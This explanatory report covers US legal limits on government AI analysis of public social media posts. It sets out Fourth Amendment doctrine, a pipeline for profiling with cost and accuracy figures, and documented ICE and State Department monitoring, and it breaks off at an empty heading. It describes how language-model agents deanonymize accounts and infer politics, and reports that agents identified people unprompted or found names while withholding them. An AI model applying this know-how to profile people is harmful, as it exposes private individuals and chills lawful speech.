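# Legal limits on government use of AI to analyze public online posts

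## The question and the law it turns on

A police officer who suspects a man of planning an assault can open his public social media page and read it. An agency can also use software to collect the public posts of everyone in a city, almost none of whom it suspects of wrongdoing, and score each author for hostility or political leaning. Both cases involve only public posts, meaning anything published online that people can read without special permission, even if they need an ordinary account. A fairly new legal question is whether United States law treats the two cases differently, and whether it limits mass collection and scoring at all.

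The Brennan Center, a policy institute that wants tighter limits, reports in *Closing the Social Media Surveillance Loophole* (2026) that the law places few restrictions on government access to publicly available social media, and that courts and legislatures have done little to add any.

One reason older law could leave an officer's reading unrestricted is that officers could never read very much. Reading takes time, and an agency has only so many officers. Justice Samuel Alito made this point about following cars in the U.S. Supreme Court's *US v. Jones* (2012), where police had fixed a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for four weeks. He wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical. Following the car by eye for that long would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, and only an unusually important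 investigation could have justified the expense. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, by Bankston and Soltani, compared the costs of different tracking methods and argued that courts should make the fall in cost part of the law. Soltani estimated that tracking a suspect by GPS costs 28 times less than assigning officers to follow him, according to the IAPP's *Tracking Equipment Keeps Getting Cheaper, Study Finds*. The gap is presumably wider for posts, since running software on one more account costs almost nothing, while an agency must pay for an officer's time to read each one.

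However, the high cost of surveillance was never a legal limit on it. The majority in *Jones* observed that, under the Court's earlier cases, a large team could probably have watched the car by eye for four weeks lawfully. It left open whether tracking the car electronically for that long, without touching it, would violate the Constitution. An agency therefore breaks no rule merely because automation makes reading public posts cheaper, and any legal limit must have another basis.

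### The Fourth Amendment in outline

The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. It also sets conditions for a warrant, a judge's or magistrate's written permission to search.

The legal limits depend mostly on whether the government has conducted a "search", a term that is narrower in constitutional law than in ordinary speech. As the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains, the government conducts a search if it physically intrudes on a protected area to get information, or if it violates an expectation of privacy that society recognizes as reasonable. An officer who types a name into a search box may do neither, in which case the Fourth Amendment does not require a warrant, suspicion, or a stated reason.

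The test of reasonable expectations comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a recorder to the outside of a public telephone booth and taped Katz passing on betting information to people in other cities. They never entered the booth, and under earlier cases that meant there was no search. The Court held that they had conducted a search anyway. Anyone could see Katz because the booth was partly glass, but he had closed the door to shut out the "uninvited ear". Under the test in Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurring opinion, which courts still use, the person must actually have expected privacy, and society must accept that expectation as reasonable.

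*Katz* extended the Fourth Amendment to conversations, but the same passage said that the amendment does not protect what a person "knowingly exposes to the public," even at home. Harlan added that people talking in the open could not complain of being overheard. A public post seems clearly unprotected under this rule, because its author has shown no wish to keep it private. Two later doctrines complicate the analysis. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose protection for information they hand to a company, and under the mosaic theory, many lawful observations might together amount to a search.

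The test has well-known weaknesses. Alito noted in *Jones* that it is partly circular, since technology can change what people expect, and people may come to accept a loss of privacy as inevitable. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch complained that nobody knows whether the test concerns the privacy people expect or the privacy they ought to expect. The difference would matter for posts, because people may well expect strangers to see what they publish without expecting an agency to compile it all, and a judge who looked to actual expectations could give weight to that. But the majority in *Chatrie* kept the test, noting that the Court had applied it for some 60 years.

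Police usually need a warrant before they conduct a search, though there are exceptions, such as emergencies. A magistrate may issue one only on probable cause, which *Chatrie* describes as a fair probability that evidence of a crime will turn up in the place searched. The warrant must also be particular, meaning it must define the scope of the search closely enough to prevent general rummaging. It is hard to see how a monitoring program, a standing effort to collect or analyze many people's posts, could meet those conditions for people nobody suspects. A ruling that mass analysis is a search might therefore come close to forbidding it.

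How close is uncertain. In *Chatrie*, the police used a warrant to make Google hand over location data for every phone it had recorded within 150 meters of a credit union around the time it was robbed. The first batch covered 19 users. The Supreme Court held that obtaining the data was a search and sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether such a warrant can be valid.

The main remedy for an unlawful search in criminal cases is the exclusionary rule, which bars prosecutors from using the resulting evidence at trial. The Congressional Research Service's *Herring v. United States* explains that the rule is meant to deter the government from violating the Fourth Amendment. Since 1984 the Court has recognized a good-faith exception, which allows the evidence when officers reasonably relied on, for example, a warrant that later proved invalid. Justia's *Narrowing Application of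 the Exclusionary Rule* recounts that a 2009 decision limited the rule further, so that exclusion now serves to deter deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, and in some circumstances recurring or systemic negligence.

In *Chatrie*, the trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. The Supreme Court left the good-faith question for the appeals court to reconsider, and Alito, dissenting, put Chatrie's chances of getting the evidence thrown out at "virtually zero". Tokson and Gentithes (2025), in *The Reality of the Good Faith Exception*, argue that the good-faith exception also encourages judges to avoid the underlying constitutional question, so that the law stops developing. The Court did answer that question in *Chatrie*, though Alito objected that it should have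 dismissed the case or decided it on good faith alone.

The exclusionary rule helps a defendant on trial. If a monitoring program produces only a file or a watch list, there may never be a trial at which a judge could exclude evidence.

The First Amendment, which protects speech and association, adds a limit that does not depend on privacy. The Brennan Center points out that the government may not punish people for protected opinions, even if they expressed them publicly. A harder question is whether monitoring speech can itself violate the amendment by discouraging people from expressing lawful opinions, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

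### Three kinds of data and four acts

Arguments about online surveillance often run together three kinds of data that the law treats differently.

The agency can see public posts on the same terms as everyone else. Commercially available information is data about people that companies sell, such as location records from phone apps. The agency buys it without compelling anyone to disclose it. To get private records, such as direct messages, the agency has to demand them from the company that holds them. The Stored Communications Act, a federal statute, governs many of these demands. According to the Congressional Research Service, the legal process required under the Act ranges from a subpoena up to a warrant, depending on what the government wants.

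In *Chatrie*, police obtained private records held by Google, so the decision does not settle what an agency may do with public posts. It is also a common mistake to assume that an agency may read someone's private messages because other posts in the same account are public. Public and private data can be hard to separate in practice. Some monitoring tools that agencies subscribe to work mainly on public posts but add purchased data to them. Some agency rules also use "publicly available information" to mean anything a person may lawfully see, request or buy, which can put a purchased location record in the same category as a post.

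A law's effect also depends on which act it regulates. Suppose an agency downloads every public post about a planned march and keeps the posts for five years. It runs a language model over them to estimate each author's politics and identify the likely organizers, then sends agents to question some of those people. The agency has collected the posts, stored them, analyzed them and acted on the results. A legislature could restrict any one of these steps without restricting the others.

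Fourth Amendment law focuses on how the government collects information. In *Chatrie*, the search took place when the police acquired the data. If collecting a public post is not a search, the amendment does little to limit what the agency does with the post afterwards. The First Amendment applies most clearly when the government acts against someone because of an opinion. Storage and analysis fall between these two stages, and software has changed them the most. Justice Sonia Sotomayor worried in *Jones* that the government could store tracking records and mine them for years, which it could also do with posts.

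A ban on collecting posts would also prevent the later steps, but the agency would lose useful information along with harmful information. A ban only on acting on the information would let the agency keep the file, and people who knew about the file might still censor what they wrote.

### Where a limit could come from

A limit on any of these acts could come from the Constitution, a statute, an agency's own rules or a contract. These limits differ in how easily someone can undo them and who can enforce them.

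| Source of the limit | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | The Supreme Court, by reading it differently; Congress and the states, by amendment | Judges, when a defendant challenges evidence or when someone with standing (a concrete injury that a court can remedy) sues |
| Statute | Congress, or a state legislature for state and local agencies | Depends on the statute: courts, prosecutors, inspectors general, sometimes the people affected |
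| Agency rule | The agency or its political superiors, often without a vote in Congress | Mainly the agency's own supervisors and watchdogs; courts in some cases |
| Contract | The company and the agency | The company and the agency, and rarely the people whose posts are at stake |

A constitutional ruling is the hardest of these to reverse, but courts can't issue one until a suitable case reaches them. Alito argued in *Jones* that a statute may be the best answer when technology changes quickly, because legislators can judge public attitudes and draw detailed lines. He gave the example of wiretapping, which has been governed mostly by the comprehensive statute Congress passed soon after *Katz*.

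Agency rules are quicker to write and to drop, and *Katz* shows the risk of relying on them. The agents in that case recorded Katz only while he was in the phone booth, and when they once picked up someone else's voice, they did not listen to it. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that they had shown restraint but ruled against the government because the agents, not a judge, had set the limits. That reasoning applies only to searches. Where reading public posts is not a search, the main limit may be the kind of self-restraint the Court found inadequate in *Katz*.

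Contractual limits on government use of AI drew wide attention in 2026 through a dispute between the federal government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the dispute was reportedly partly over Anthropic's wish to keep its products from being used for mass domestic surveillance. A contract term like that can directly restrict the analysis of posts, because the agency needs the company's software to do it. But the term binds only the agency that signs it, and an agency that dislikes it can look for another supplier.

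### The case on each side

The case for leaving agencies free to analyze public posts starts with the fact that anyone can read them. It would be odd if a neighbor, an employer or a foreign government could read a post but the local police could not. People who plan violence sometimes announce it in public, and no agency has the staff to find such announcements by hand. The Supreme Court has also let police use what people expose to others. Alito's dissent in *Chatrie* lists travel on public roads, garbage left at the curb and what officers can see from the air. On this view, software only adds speed, because it works only from facts the author chose to publish.

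Critics dispute that last step. A reader learns almost nothing from one post about a late bus, but several years of such posts may show where the author lives and works, and when the house is empty. The Brennan Center argues that a person's social media trail can reveal far more than their physical movements, including religion, sexual orientation and immigration status, some of it by deduction. Sotomayor thought the right question about tracking was whether people reasonably expect the government to record and combine their movements so that it can learn their political and religious beliefs more or less at will. She was writing about GPS data, which drivers do not publish, so her argument does not automatically apply to posts, although her concern about what the government can learn from the combined record does.

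The two sides are partly talking about different uses of the same software. The public safety argument is strongest for finding explicit threats, which requires little inference about their authors, while the objection is strongest for estimating the politics of people who have threatened nobody. A law could in principle allow the first use and restrict the second.

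## How software turns public posts into profiles and alerts

Software that looks for explicit threats works in much the same way as software that estimates people's politics, though the two uses may deserve different legal treatment. An agency, or a company working for it, gathers posts and narrows them in stages to a list of people. A system may skip some stages, and one language model can handle several at once.

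| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Public pages, platform data feeds, vendors' archives | A database of posts with their authors and dates |
| Linking | Accounts on one or more sites | A guess that two accounts share an owner, or a real name |
| Classification | A post | A label for its topic, sentiment or threat level |
| Inference | Many posts by one author | Traits the author never stated, such as location or politics |
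| Ranking | Labels, links and traits for everyone | An ordered list, or an alert when a score passes a threshold |
| Human review | The top of the list | A decision to drop the matter, keep watching or act |

### The cost of a billion posts

Suppose an agency wants to analyze one million accounts with 1,000 posts each. At ten seconds per post, employees would need about 2.8 million hours, or roughly 1,400 staff-years of 2,000 hours. At $50 an hour, that would cost about $140 million.

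AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. At 50 tokens a post, the collection's billion posts contain about 50 billion tokens. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, tested how well 59 low-cost models, defined as those charging at most 15 cents per million input tokens, sorted short posts into categories. At 15 cents per million, 50 billion tokens cost $7,500. The real bill would be higher because a model also needs instructions, which Haman sent with every post. At September 2025 prices, the ten most accurate models cost between $1.18 and $5.10 per 50,000 posts, or about $24,000 to $102,000 for a billion.

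Stronger models cost more. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at $27 per 1,000 documents. The documents averaged about 750 words, and the model had to judge whether a person or an AI wrote each one and explain its answer. A billion jobs of that size would cost $27 million, though most posts are far shorter. An agency could also run a cheap model on everything and use the expensive one only for posts that look important. These figures exclude collection and storage, but even the highest is only about a fifth of the cost of the staff.

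### Collecting the posts

Software can collect posts by scraping, which means loading public pages automatically and copying what they show. Some platforms also offer data feeds that deliver posts in bulk, and vendors sell access to archives and search tools. The collected data can include more than the text of posts. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026), which urges Congress to bar federally funded police from scoring the sentiment of whole populations, lists likes, comments, follows and tags among the data used to infer political values.

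The resulting database is a skewed sample. Platforms try to block some automated collection, and a person who posts ten times a day leaves far more to analyze than one who only reads. The database also includes inauthentic posts. Just Security's *Advances in AI Increase Risks of Government Social Media Monitoring*, published during the Biden administration, warned that bots and AI-generated text could offset some of the gains from better analysis.

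### Linking accounts to people

Many accounts don't show their owner's real name. Until recently, identifying the owner could take a skilled investigator hours, which protected most people because they weren't worth that much effort.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models remove that protection. To avoid exposing anyone, the researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the names and links, then gave an AI agent with web search a description of each user. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so trying every account in the million-account example would cost $1 million to $4 million.

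In a larger test, the team matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they tuned the system so that 99% of its answers were correct, it found 45% of the matches, while an older statistical method found 0.1%. When they accepted one wrong answer in ten, it found about 55%, and they estimate this would fall only to about 45% with a million candidates.

These results probably overstate how many people an agency could identify, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because people who link their accounts in public are not trying to hide. People who write more are also easier to match. The team split each Reddit user's comments about films into two artificial accounts and tried to match them, again accepting one wrong answer in ten. They matched 3% of users whose two accounts had one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more in common.

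The newest models can sometimes identify an author without searching. Desai and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 single Reddit comments that were newer than its training data, with no web access and no list of candidates. It gave the right username for 31% of all the comments, 69% of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, and 2% of those by inactive users. It also identified the writers of 55% of about 15,000 unpublished, anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. The model probably recognizes people whose writing was in its training data, so prolific posters are the most exposed.

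The choice of model affects how often the software confidently names the wrong person. Only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers were both wrong and at least 80% confident, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model anyone can download. Having an AI paraphrase the comments first gave some protection, lowering Claude Opus 5.5's success rate from about 17% to 10%. Opus 5.5 also wrote comments in the style of particular users, and for 45% of the accounts it recognized best, it then attributed at least one of its own imitations to the real person. An agency that relied on style alone could therefore blame someone for a post they never wrote.

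A rule against naming people may not stop AI agents from working out who they are. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents ordinary analysis tasks using records without names and an overlapping second source. Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases without being asked. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people, and the strongest agents identified 47% to 48% of them. In a further test, privacy instructions cut the agents' accuracy from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld a name, the agent had already found it while searching, so anyone with access to the search records could have found it too.

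### Classifying each post

The simplest classifiers match keywords. Just Security reported that popular monitoring tools often still relied on keyword matching and could mistake talk about a video game for a threat. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites *Mixed Messages*, a 2017 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, on the limited accuracy of early systems. Language models take the surrounding words into account, which has fixed some of the old problems.

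Sarcasm is the clearest example of the improvement. Haman used 1,000 synthetic posts about academic research, half of them sarcastic criticisms that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, had misread. Several low-cost 2025 models read all of those correctly. But on a balanced set of posts, the 59 models recognized an average of about 52% of the sarcastic ones, and one small model that runs on an ordinary computer caught only 4% of the hard cases. The test was also easier than real life, because Haman kept only English posts whose meaning three leading models agreed on. On a real platform, even a person may be unable to tell whether a stranger is joking.

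Progress on dialect is harder to see. In 2021, Halevy and colleagues found that software for detecting toxic language rated African American English as more toxic than standard English with the same meaning, according to Abdullah and Orji's *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026). Abdullah and Orji ran a similar comparison on ten newer downloadable models. They took 260 statements in African American English, along with standard English versions, from an earlier collection of Twitter posts, and added versions in two Nigerian varieties that a language model had produced. They measured how strongly each model associated the writer with good or bad qualities in a tenant, neighbor or roommate. All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to worse qualities than standard American English. Some models also misread the dialect itself. *LLMs Silently Correct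 African American English* (2026) reports that six models tended to continue such text in standard English, especially after phrases like "ain't nobody".

Reclaimed slurs cause similar problems. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compared the judgments of eight current moderation systems and language models with those of community members on three slurs. None reliably agreed with the community members, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Spelling out the definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions, which suggests that an agency can't fix the problem just by writing better instructions.

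None of these studies tested threat detection, so they don't provide an error rate for a monitoring program. They suggest, however, that an average error rate can hide a large difference between groups. If 100,000 of the million authors wrote in the same dialect, and the software wrongly flagged 3% of them instead of 1%, the list would include about 2,000 more harmless people, all from that group.

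Accuracy also varies by language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research showing that multilingual models work substantially better in English and that their performance differs greatly among 15 African languages. Most safety tests leave out posts that mix languages, although people in multilingual societies often write that way.

These errors can make an agency miss threats or see threats that aren't there. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) tested a model trained mainly on English against hate speech in other languages. The model did poorly on slurs and almost perfectly on harmless text, so a monitoring tool with the same weakness would err mostly by missing hate speech. Bad translation can make harmless text look threatening. Just Security recounts that Instagram inserted the word "terrorist" when translating some users' Arabic profiles into English.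 The originals contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and a common phrase praising God.

Some apparent errors are disagreements about definitions. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), a study of 14 languages, notes that human labelers also differ over what counts as hate speech. Slang and memes change quickly, as *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) points out, so a classifier that works today may not work next year.

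### Inferring what people did not say

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complained online about waiting for a "hook turn". The commuter did not mention a city, but GPT-4 concluded that they were from Melbourne, where drivers make that unusual turn.

The team took 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, all at least seven years old, and labeled up to eight traits for each author by hand. They compared nine models' guesses with these labels. GPT-4 did best, getting about 85% of its first guesses right. It was right on sex 98% of the time, on location 86% and on income 63%. The researchers estimated that the models cost 1/100 as much as human labelers and took 1/240 of the time.

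The 85% figure measures agreement with careful readers more than accuracy about the people who posted, because the researchers also inferred the labels from posts. They also chose forums likely to reveal personal facts and dropped labels they were unsure about. Even after commercial software removed place names and similar details, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time.

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models could infer the politics of about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were popular in either a conservative or a Democratic forum. They scored the guesses by F1, which combines false alarms and misses; a perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5 here. Using a user's comments from a single nonpolitical forum, GPT-4o scored 0.61. When the researchers combined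 its most confident guesses across all of that user's nonpolitical forums, it scored 0.80, close to the 0.83 it scored using political comments. Comments about religion, economics and health revealed more about users' politics than comments about sports or music.

Together, a person's posts can thus reveal what hardly any of them reveals alone, which is the effect behind the mosaic theory. But a score of 0.80 still means the model got roughly one user in five wrong. At that rate, the agency in the example would assign the wrong party to about 200,000 of its million authors. The number could be higher, because Lee and colleagues tested committed partisans and left out people with mixed views or none. It could be lower with current models, since GPT-4o dates from 2024.

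### Ranking people and counting false alarms

Ranking software combines the labels, links and inferred traits into a score for each person, and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold that the agency or its vendor sets. Even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare.

Suppose 100 of the million accounts pose a real threat, and the software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It correctly flags 90 accounts, misses ten threats, and wrongly flags 9,999 accounts, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the software would miss more of the real threats.

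The rate of false flags would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000 for half the flags to be right. Models come close to that rate on some tasks. Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon misclassified only one of 9,687 human-written documents as AI text. Threats are harder to detect, because people disagree about what counts as one and researchers have few real attackers to test on.

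The 1% in the example is a rate per account. A system that judged posts one at a time and flagged anyone with a single suspicious post would need to be much more accurate. With a 1% error rate per post, it would flag practically everyone who had posted 1,000 times. To flag only 1% of harmless accounts with that many posts, it could misjudge no more than about one post in 100,000, assuming the mistakes were independent.

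Older programs seem to have had a similar problem. In 2021, lawyers at the Department of Homeland Security reviewed the work of agents who searched social media for emerging threats and found that it had yielded "information of limited value", according to Just Security. Better models could produce more useful information, but real threats would be no more common.

By the same arithmetic, an agency also has a reason to use the software. An account picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, while a flagged account has a chance of about 1 in 112. That difference may justify reading the person's posts more closely, but it probably can't justify much more without other evidence.

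### Human review

In the example, reviewers have 10,089 flagged accounts to check. Reading every post on those accounts, at ten seconds per post, would take about 28,000 hours, or 14 staff-years, which is 1% of the original job. An agency short of staff might have reviewers read only the post that set off the alert. At a minute per account, one employee could finish in about a month, but would see little of the context that shows whether a post was a joke or a song lyric.

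Reviewers may also rely too heavily on the software's answer. Haman cites a 2025 experiment by Schroeder and colleagues in which people who saw a language model's suggestions changed how they labeled subjective material. A reviewer who sees 111 false alarms for every real threat may instead start to dismiss every alarm.

Human review works better for threats than for inferred traits. A reviewer can read an alleged threat and judge whether it is one. But if the software has inferred someone's political party from posts about religion and health, the reviewer has no post to check the answer against and can do little more than guess again.

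## Documented government monitoring programs

Federal agencies have run monitoring programs under presidents of both parties, and some police departments buy similar services. They have watched foreign students, critics of immigration enforcement, racial justice protesters and opponents of pandemic lockdowns, usually citing safety or national security.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs most of the federal programs. DHS includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications for green cards, work permits and citizenship.

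The evidence varies in strength. Contract documents show what an agency asked for, which may be more than it got. News reports often rely on unnamed officials, and legal complaints contain allegations the government may dispute.

| Program | Tool or vendor | Whose posts | What drew attention | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Catch and Revoke", State Department and DHS, from 2025 | Undisclosed AI tools; ICE analysts | Foreign students and academics | Apparent support for Hamas; protest activity | Reporting; trial testimony; government documents |
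| Visa and benefit checks, State Department and USCIS, expanded from 2025 | Mostly undisclosed | Applicants | Support for terrorism; antisemitic or "anti-American" views | Government announcements; lawsuit allegations |
| Threat monitoring, ICE, from 2020 or earlier | Barbaricum, later Amivero | Anyone posting about ICE | Threats; also "negative references" | Government documents; reporting |
| Protest reports, DHS, 2020 | DHS analysts | Protesters and two journalists | Unrest in Portland; leaked documents | Reporting; internal review |
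| Internet Covert Operations Program, Postal Inspection Service, 2021 | Commercial search software | People discussing protests | Protest plans and possible violence | Leaked bulletin; inspector general |
| Police alerts, Los Angeles, 2023–24 | Dataminr | People posting about local events | Protests and emergencies | Police emails |

### Foreign students and "Catch and Revoke"

The State Department started "Catch and Revoke" in early 2025 to cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. The effort included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts, according to senior officials quoted in Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (2025). Reviewers looked for sympathy with terrorism expressed after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. One official said a post could be grounds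 for revocation if it appeared to endorse the attack and looked "pro-Hamas".

The same official argued that a department serious about national security would be negligent to ignore publicly available information, and that earlier governments had lacked AI as a resource. Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a different reason. According to the Washington Examiner, he said the department would refuse a visa to anyone who announced in advance that they were coming to stir up antisemitic activity and shut down universities. He argued that a student who does those things after arriving should lose the visa too.

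More detail about the work came out at a trial in Boston in July 2025, where the American Association of University Professors challenged the government's treatment of foreign students and academics. Peter Hatch, an official at Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's investigative branch, testified about a "Tiger Team" that began work that March. The team worked from a pool of up to 5,000 protesters and produced about 200 reports on people who might have broken the law, according to First Amendment Watch. The longest list of names came from Canary Mission, a private website that profiles people it accuses of hating Israel, Jews or the United States.

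According to Good Morning America, Hatch said his intelligence office then sent its reports to HSI's national security division, which summarized them in letters to the State Department, and the State Department decided whether to act. He said he had never seen this process used since 2019.

Hatch testified that private groups supplied most of the names and human analysts wrote the reports. The AI-assisted reviews may have run separately at the State Department, or they may have mattered less than the officials suggested to Axios. The testimony is stronger evidence that the government punished people for their posts than that it used software to identify them.

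In January 2026 the court released the reports on five of the people. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented the plaintiffs, says the reports focus on speech and associations and repeat unvetted allegations from groups like Canary Mission. One report is about Badar Khan Suri, a Georgetown University researcher. DHS cited his social media posts, online articles and academic work when it decided to detain him, according to The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper.

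The State Department reportedly revoked more than 300 student visas in the first half of 2025, according to Duke Law's *Identity of Speakers*. That figure does not show how many revocations began with an online post. In October 2025, six people lost their visas over comments about the murder of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. The department published examples of what they had written, which UAW, CWA and AFT's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) reproduces.

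The program's current status is partly unclear. The Boston judge ruled against the government in September 2025 and set aside the policy of deporting people for their speech in January 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. That order concerns deportation and does not clearly stop officials from reading posts. After the three unions sued in October 2025, a State Department spokesperson said the department would continue to revoke visas.

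### Account checks for visas and immigration benefits

The State Department proposed collecting visa applicants' social media information in 2018, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, and has required nearly all applicants to list their accounts since 2019. In 2025 it also required officers to review the accounts more closely. A March 25 directive told officers to check student applicants for support for terrorism and for hostility toward U.S. citizens or culture, including the country's government and founding principles. It also mentioned students who took part in "pro-Hamas events", according to the same project.

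The department then widened the checks in stages. Citing its cables and announcements, UAW, CWA and AFT say it tried the checks in May 2025 on people traveling to Harvard, extended them in June to all student and exchange visas, and added H-1B skilled workers and their families in December. In the June and December announcements, the department also told applicants to set their profiles to public.

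A consulate's requirement that people make their private accounts public weakens one argument for monitoring, that agencies use only what people have chosen to publish. Someone who complies with the requirement has not made much of a choice, yet anyone can then read their posts.

USCIS has similar plans for people who are already in the country. The Brennan Center (2025) reports that DHS proposed to collect account names from more than three million applicants for immigration benefits each year. USCIS announced in April 2025 that it would screen for antisemitism and in August that it would consider anti-American views.

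Citing a press report, the unions also allege that USCIS guidance from March 2026 tells officers to treat such views as "overwhelmingly negative" in green card decisions. They say the examples USCIS gave its officers included a map of Israel with the country's name crossed out and replaced with "Palestine". That example contains no threat, although USCIS has presented its vetting as a search for national security and public safety risks.

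According to the unions' complaint, both agencies' checks were still mandatory in May 2026. The unions have asked a federal court in New York to end what they call a viewpoint-based surveillance program.

### ICE and posts about ICE

The monitoring of ICE's critics raises a different problem, because anyone can post about ICE, including U.S. citizens.

In a request to contractors that became public in February 2025, ICE said that threats against its leaders, staff and buildings had increased over the previous two years. It said many had started online and some people had gone on to attack ICE facilities and employees' homes. ICE asked for real-time monitoring of social media, automatic alerts, and analysis of whether sentiment was positive, neutral or negative. It also wanted regular reports to include the "total number of negative references to ICE".

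When the contractor found a threat, ICE wanted it to search the author's earlier posts for signs of a "proclivity for violence", which could include empathy with a group that has violent tendencies. The contractor would then try to find the person's name, address, Social Security number, employer and relatives. ICE also asked for psychological profiles, facial recognition and the content of deleted messages.

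Under the request as written, contractors were to provide personal details about people who made threats, but only a count of negative references. The line between threats and criticism was vague, however. Contractors were also to look for information suggesting a "potential disruption in ICE operations", which could describe a planned protest, and to identify people whose language had reached an undefined "level of concern".

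ICE limited contractors' social media searches to publicly accessible sources and barred them from getting around access restrictions or interacting with the people whose posts they read. For the wider work, however, ICE also told them to use proprietary data.

The Intercept found that ICE's request was nearly identical to one from 2020, which had led to a $5.5 million contract with Barbaricum, a defense and intelligence company. That may explain why ICE's list of sites still included StumbleUpon, which closed in 2018. A contractor may therefore never have supplied everything on the list.

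DHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2023) describes ICE's use of software from the company Giant Oak to monitor public accounts for investigative leads. The targets were foreigners, but officials noted that some of their associates might be U.S. citizens. The Intercept reported that ICE used Giant Oak's services under both Trump and Biden to look for "derogatory" posts about the United States that could inform immigration decisions.

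Amivero, a small Virginia company, won the next monitoring contract in September 2025. The three-year order is worth up to $8.19 million, according to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026), which cites federal contract data. Sixteen companies bid, and ICE had committed $3.4 million by December 2026.

The Christian Science Monitor revealed more documents on December 1, 2026, in *Inside ICE's plan to monitor 'all social media activities'*, an investigation with the University of California, Berkeley. One, a work statement from May 2025, names nine platforms, including Facebook, X, Reddit and Bluesky. According to YAC News, contractors were to report daily on negative references to ICE and track a user's emotions, topics and posting frequency over days, weeks or months.

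Two ICE units, HSI and the Office of Professional Responsibility, oversee the monitoring, according to Maxwell (2026) in *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users*. The Office of Professional Responsibility mainly investigates misconduct by ICE employees. In an August 2025 privacy assessment, ICE wrote that both units' tools search for "threat-based keywords". ICE does not directly notify people whose posts it collects, and it offers them no way to avoid collection except to stop posting or restrict who can see their posts.

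The contract data list an average of 15 full-time staff. If each spent 2,000 hours a year reading posts, at ten seconds a post, together they would read about 10.8 million a year, or 30,000 a day. The nine platforms carry far more than that, so software must choose nearly everything the staff see, though a keyword search would be enough to do this.

In August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that ICE was paying contractors millions of dollars to scan Facebook, Instagram and X around the clock and flag posts it considered a threat to its agents or its mission, according to Raw Story's summary, *ICE builds round-the-clock hunt to unmask online accounts saying 'naughty' things* (2026). YAC News, also citing the Journal, reports that contractors compiled files on the people they flagged, with Social Security numbers, vehicle registrations and criminal histories where they could find them.

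Agents have followed up on some posts in person. In June 2026, two agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, a content creator, while she was working at a polling site in New York. Maxwell reports that they asked her to delete a post naming Jonathan Ross, the agent who shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and gave her a written warning about it. DHS later alleged that she had posted Ross's home address. Gonyea denies this, and prosecutors have reportedly not charged her.

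DHS denies that it is trying to suppress free speech or conducting mass surveillance. It says that assaults on ICE officers have risen by 1,300% and death threats by 8,000% since Trump returned to office. Even a few threats would be a good reason to look for more. But a large percentage increase can come from a low starting point, and DHS would not give YAC News's sources the yearly count of death threats behind its figure.

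Critics doubt that threats explain all of the monitoring. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former DHS chief privacy officer, said that threats against officers could not justify wholesale collection of personal information. Lauren Regan, a civil rights lawyer who has represented several people investigated over posts, said the cases she had seen involved rude remarks about ICE and nothing close to a true threat. Her clients may not be typical, and no one outside the government can compare their cases with the full set of flagged posts.

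The program could also grow. Bennett's *How ICE's plan to monitor social media 24/7 threatens privacy* describes a separate request in which ICE asked companies how they would run a round-the-clock operation to search social media for immigration enforcement. A request for information is a preliminary step and does not show that ICE bought the service.

### Protests on the left and the right

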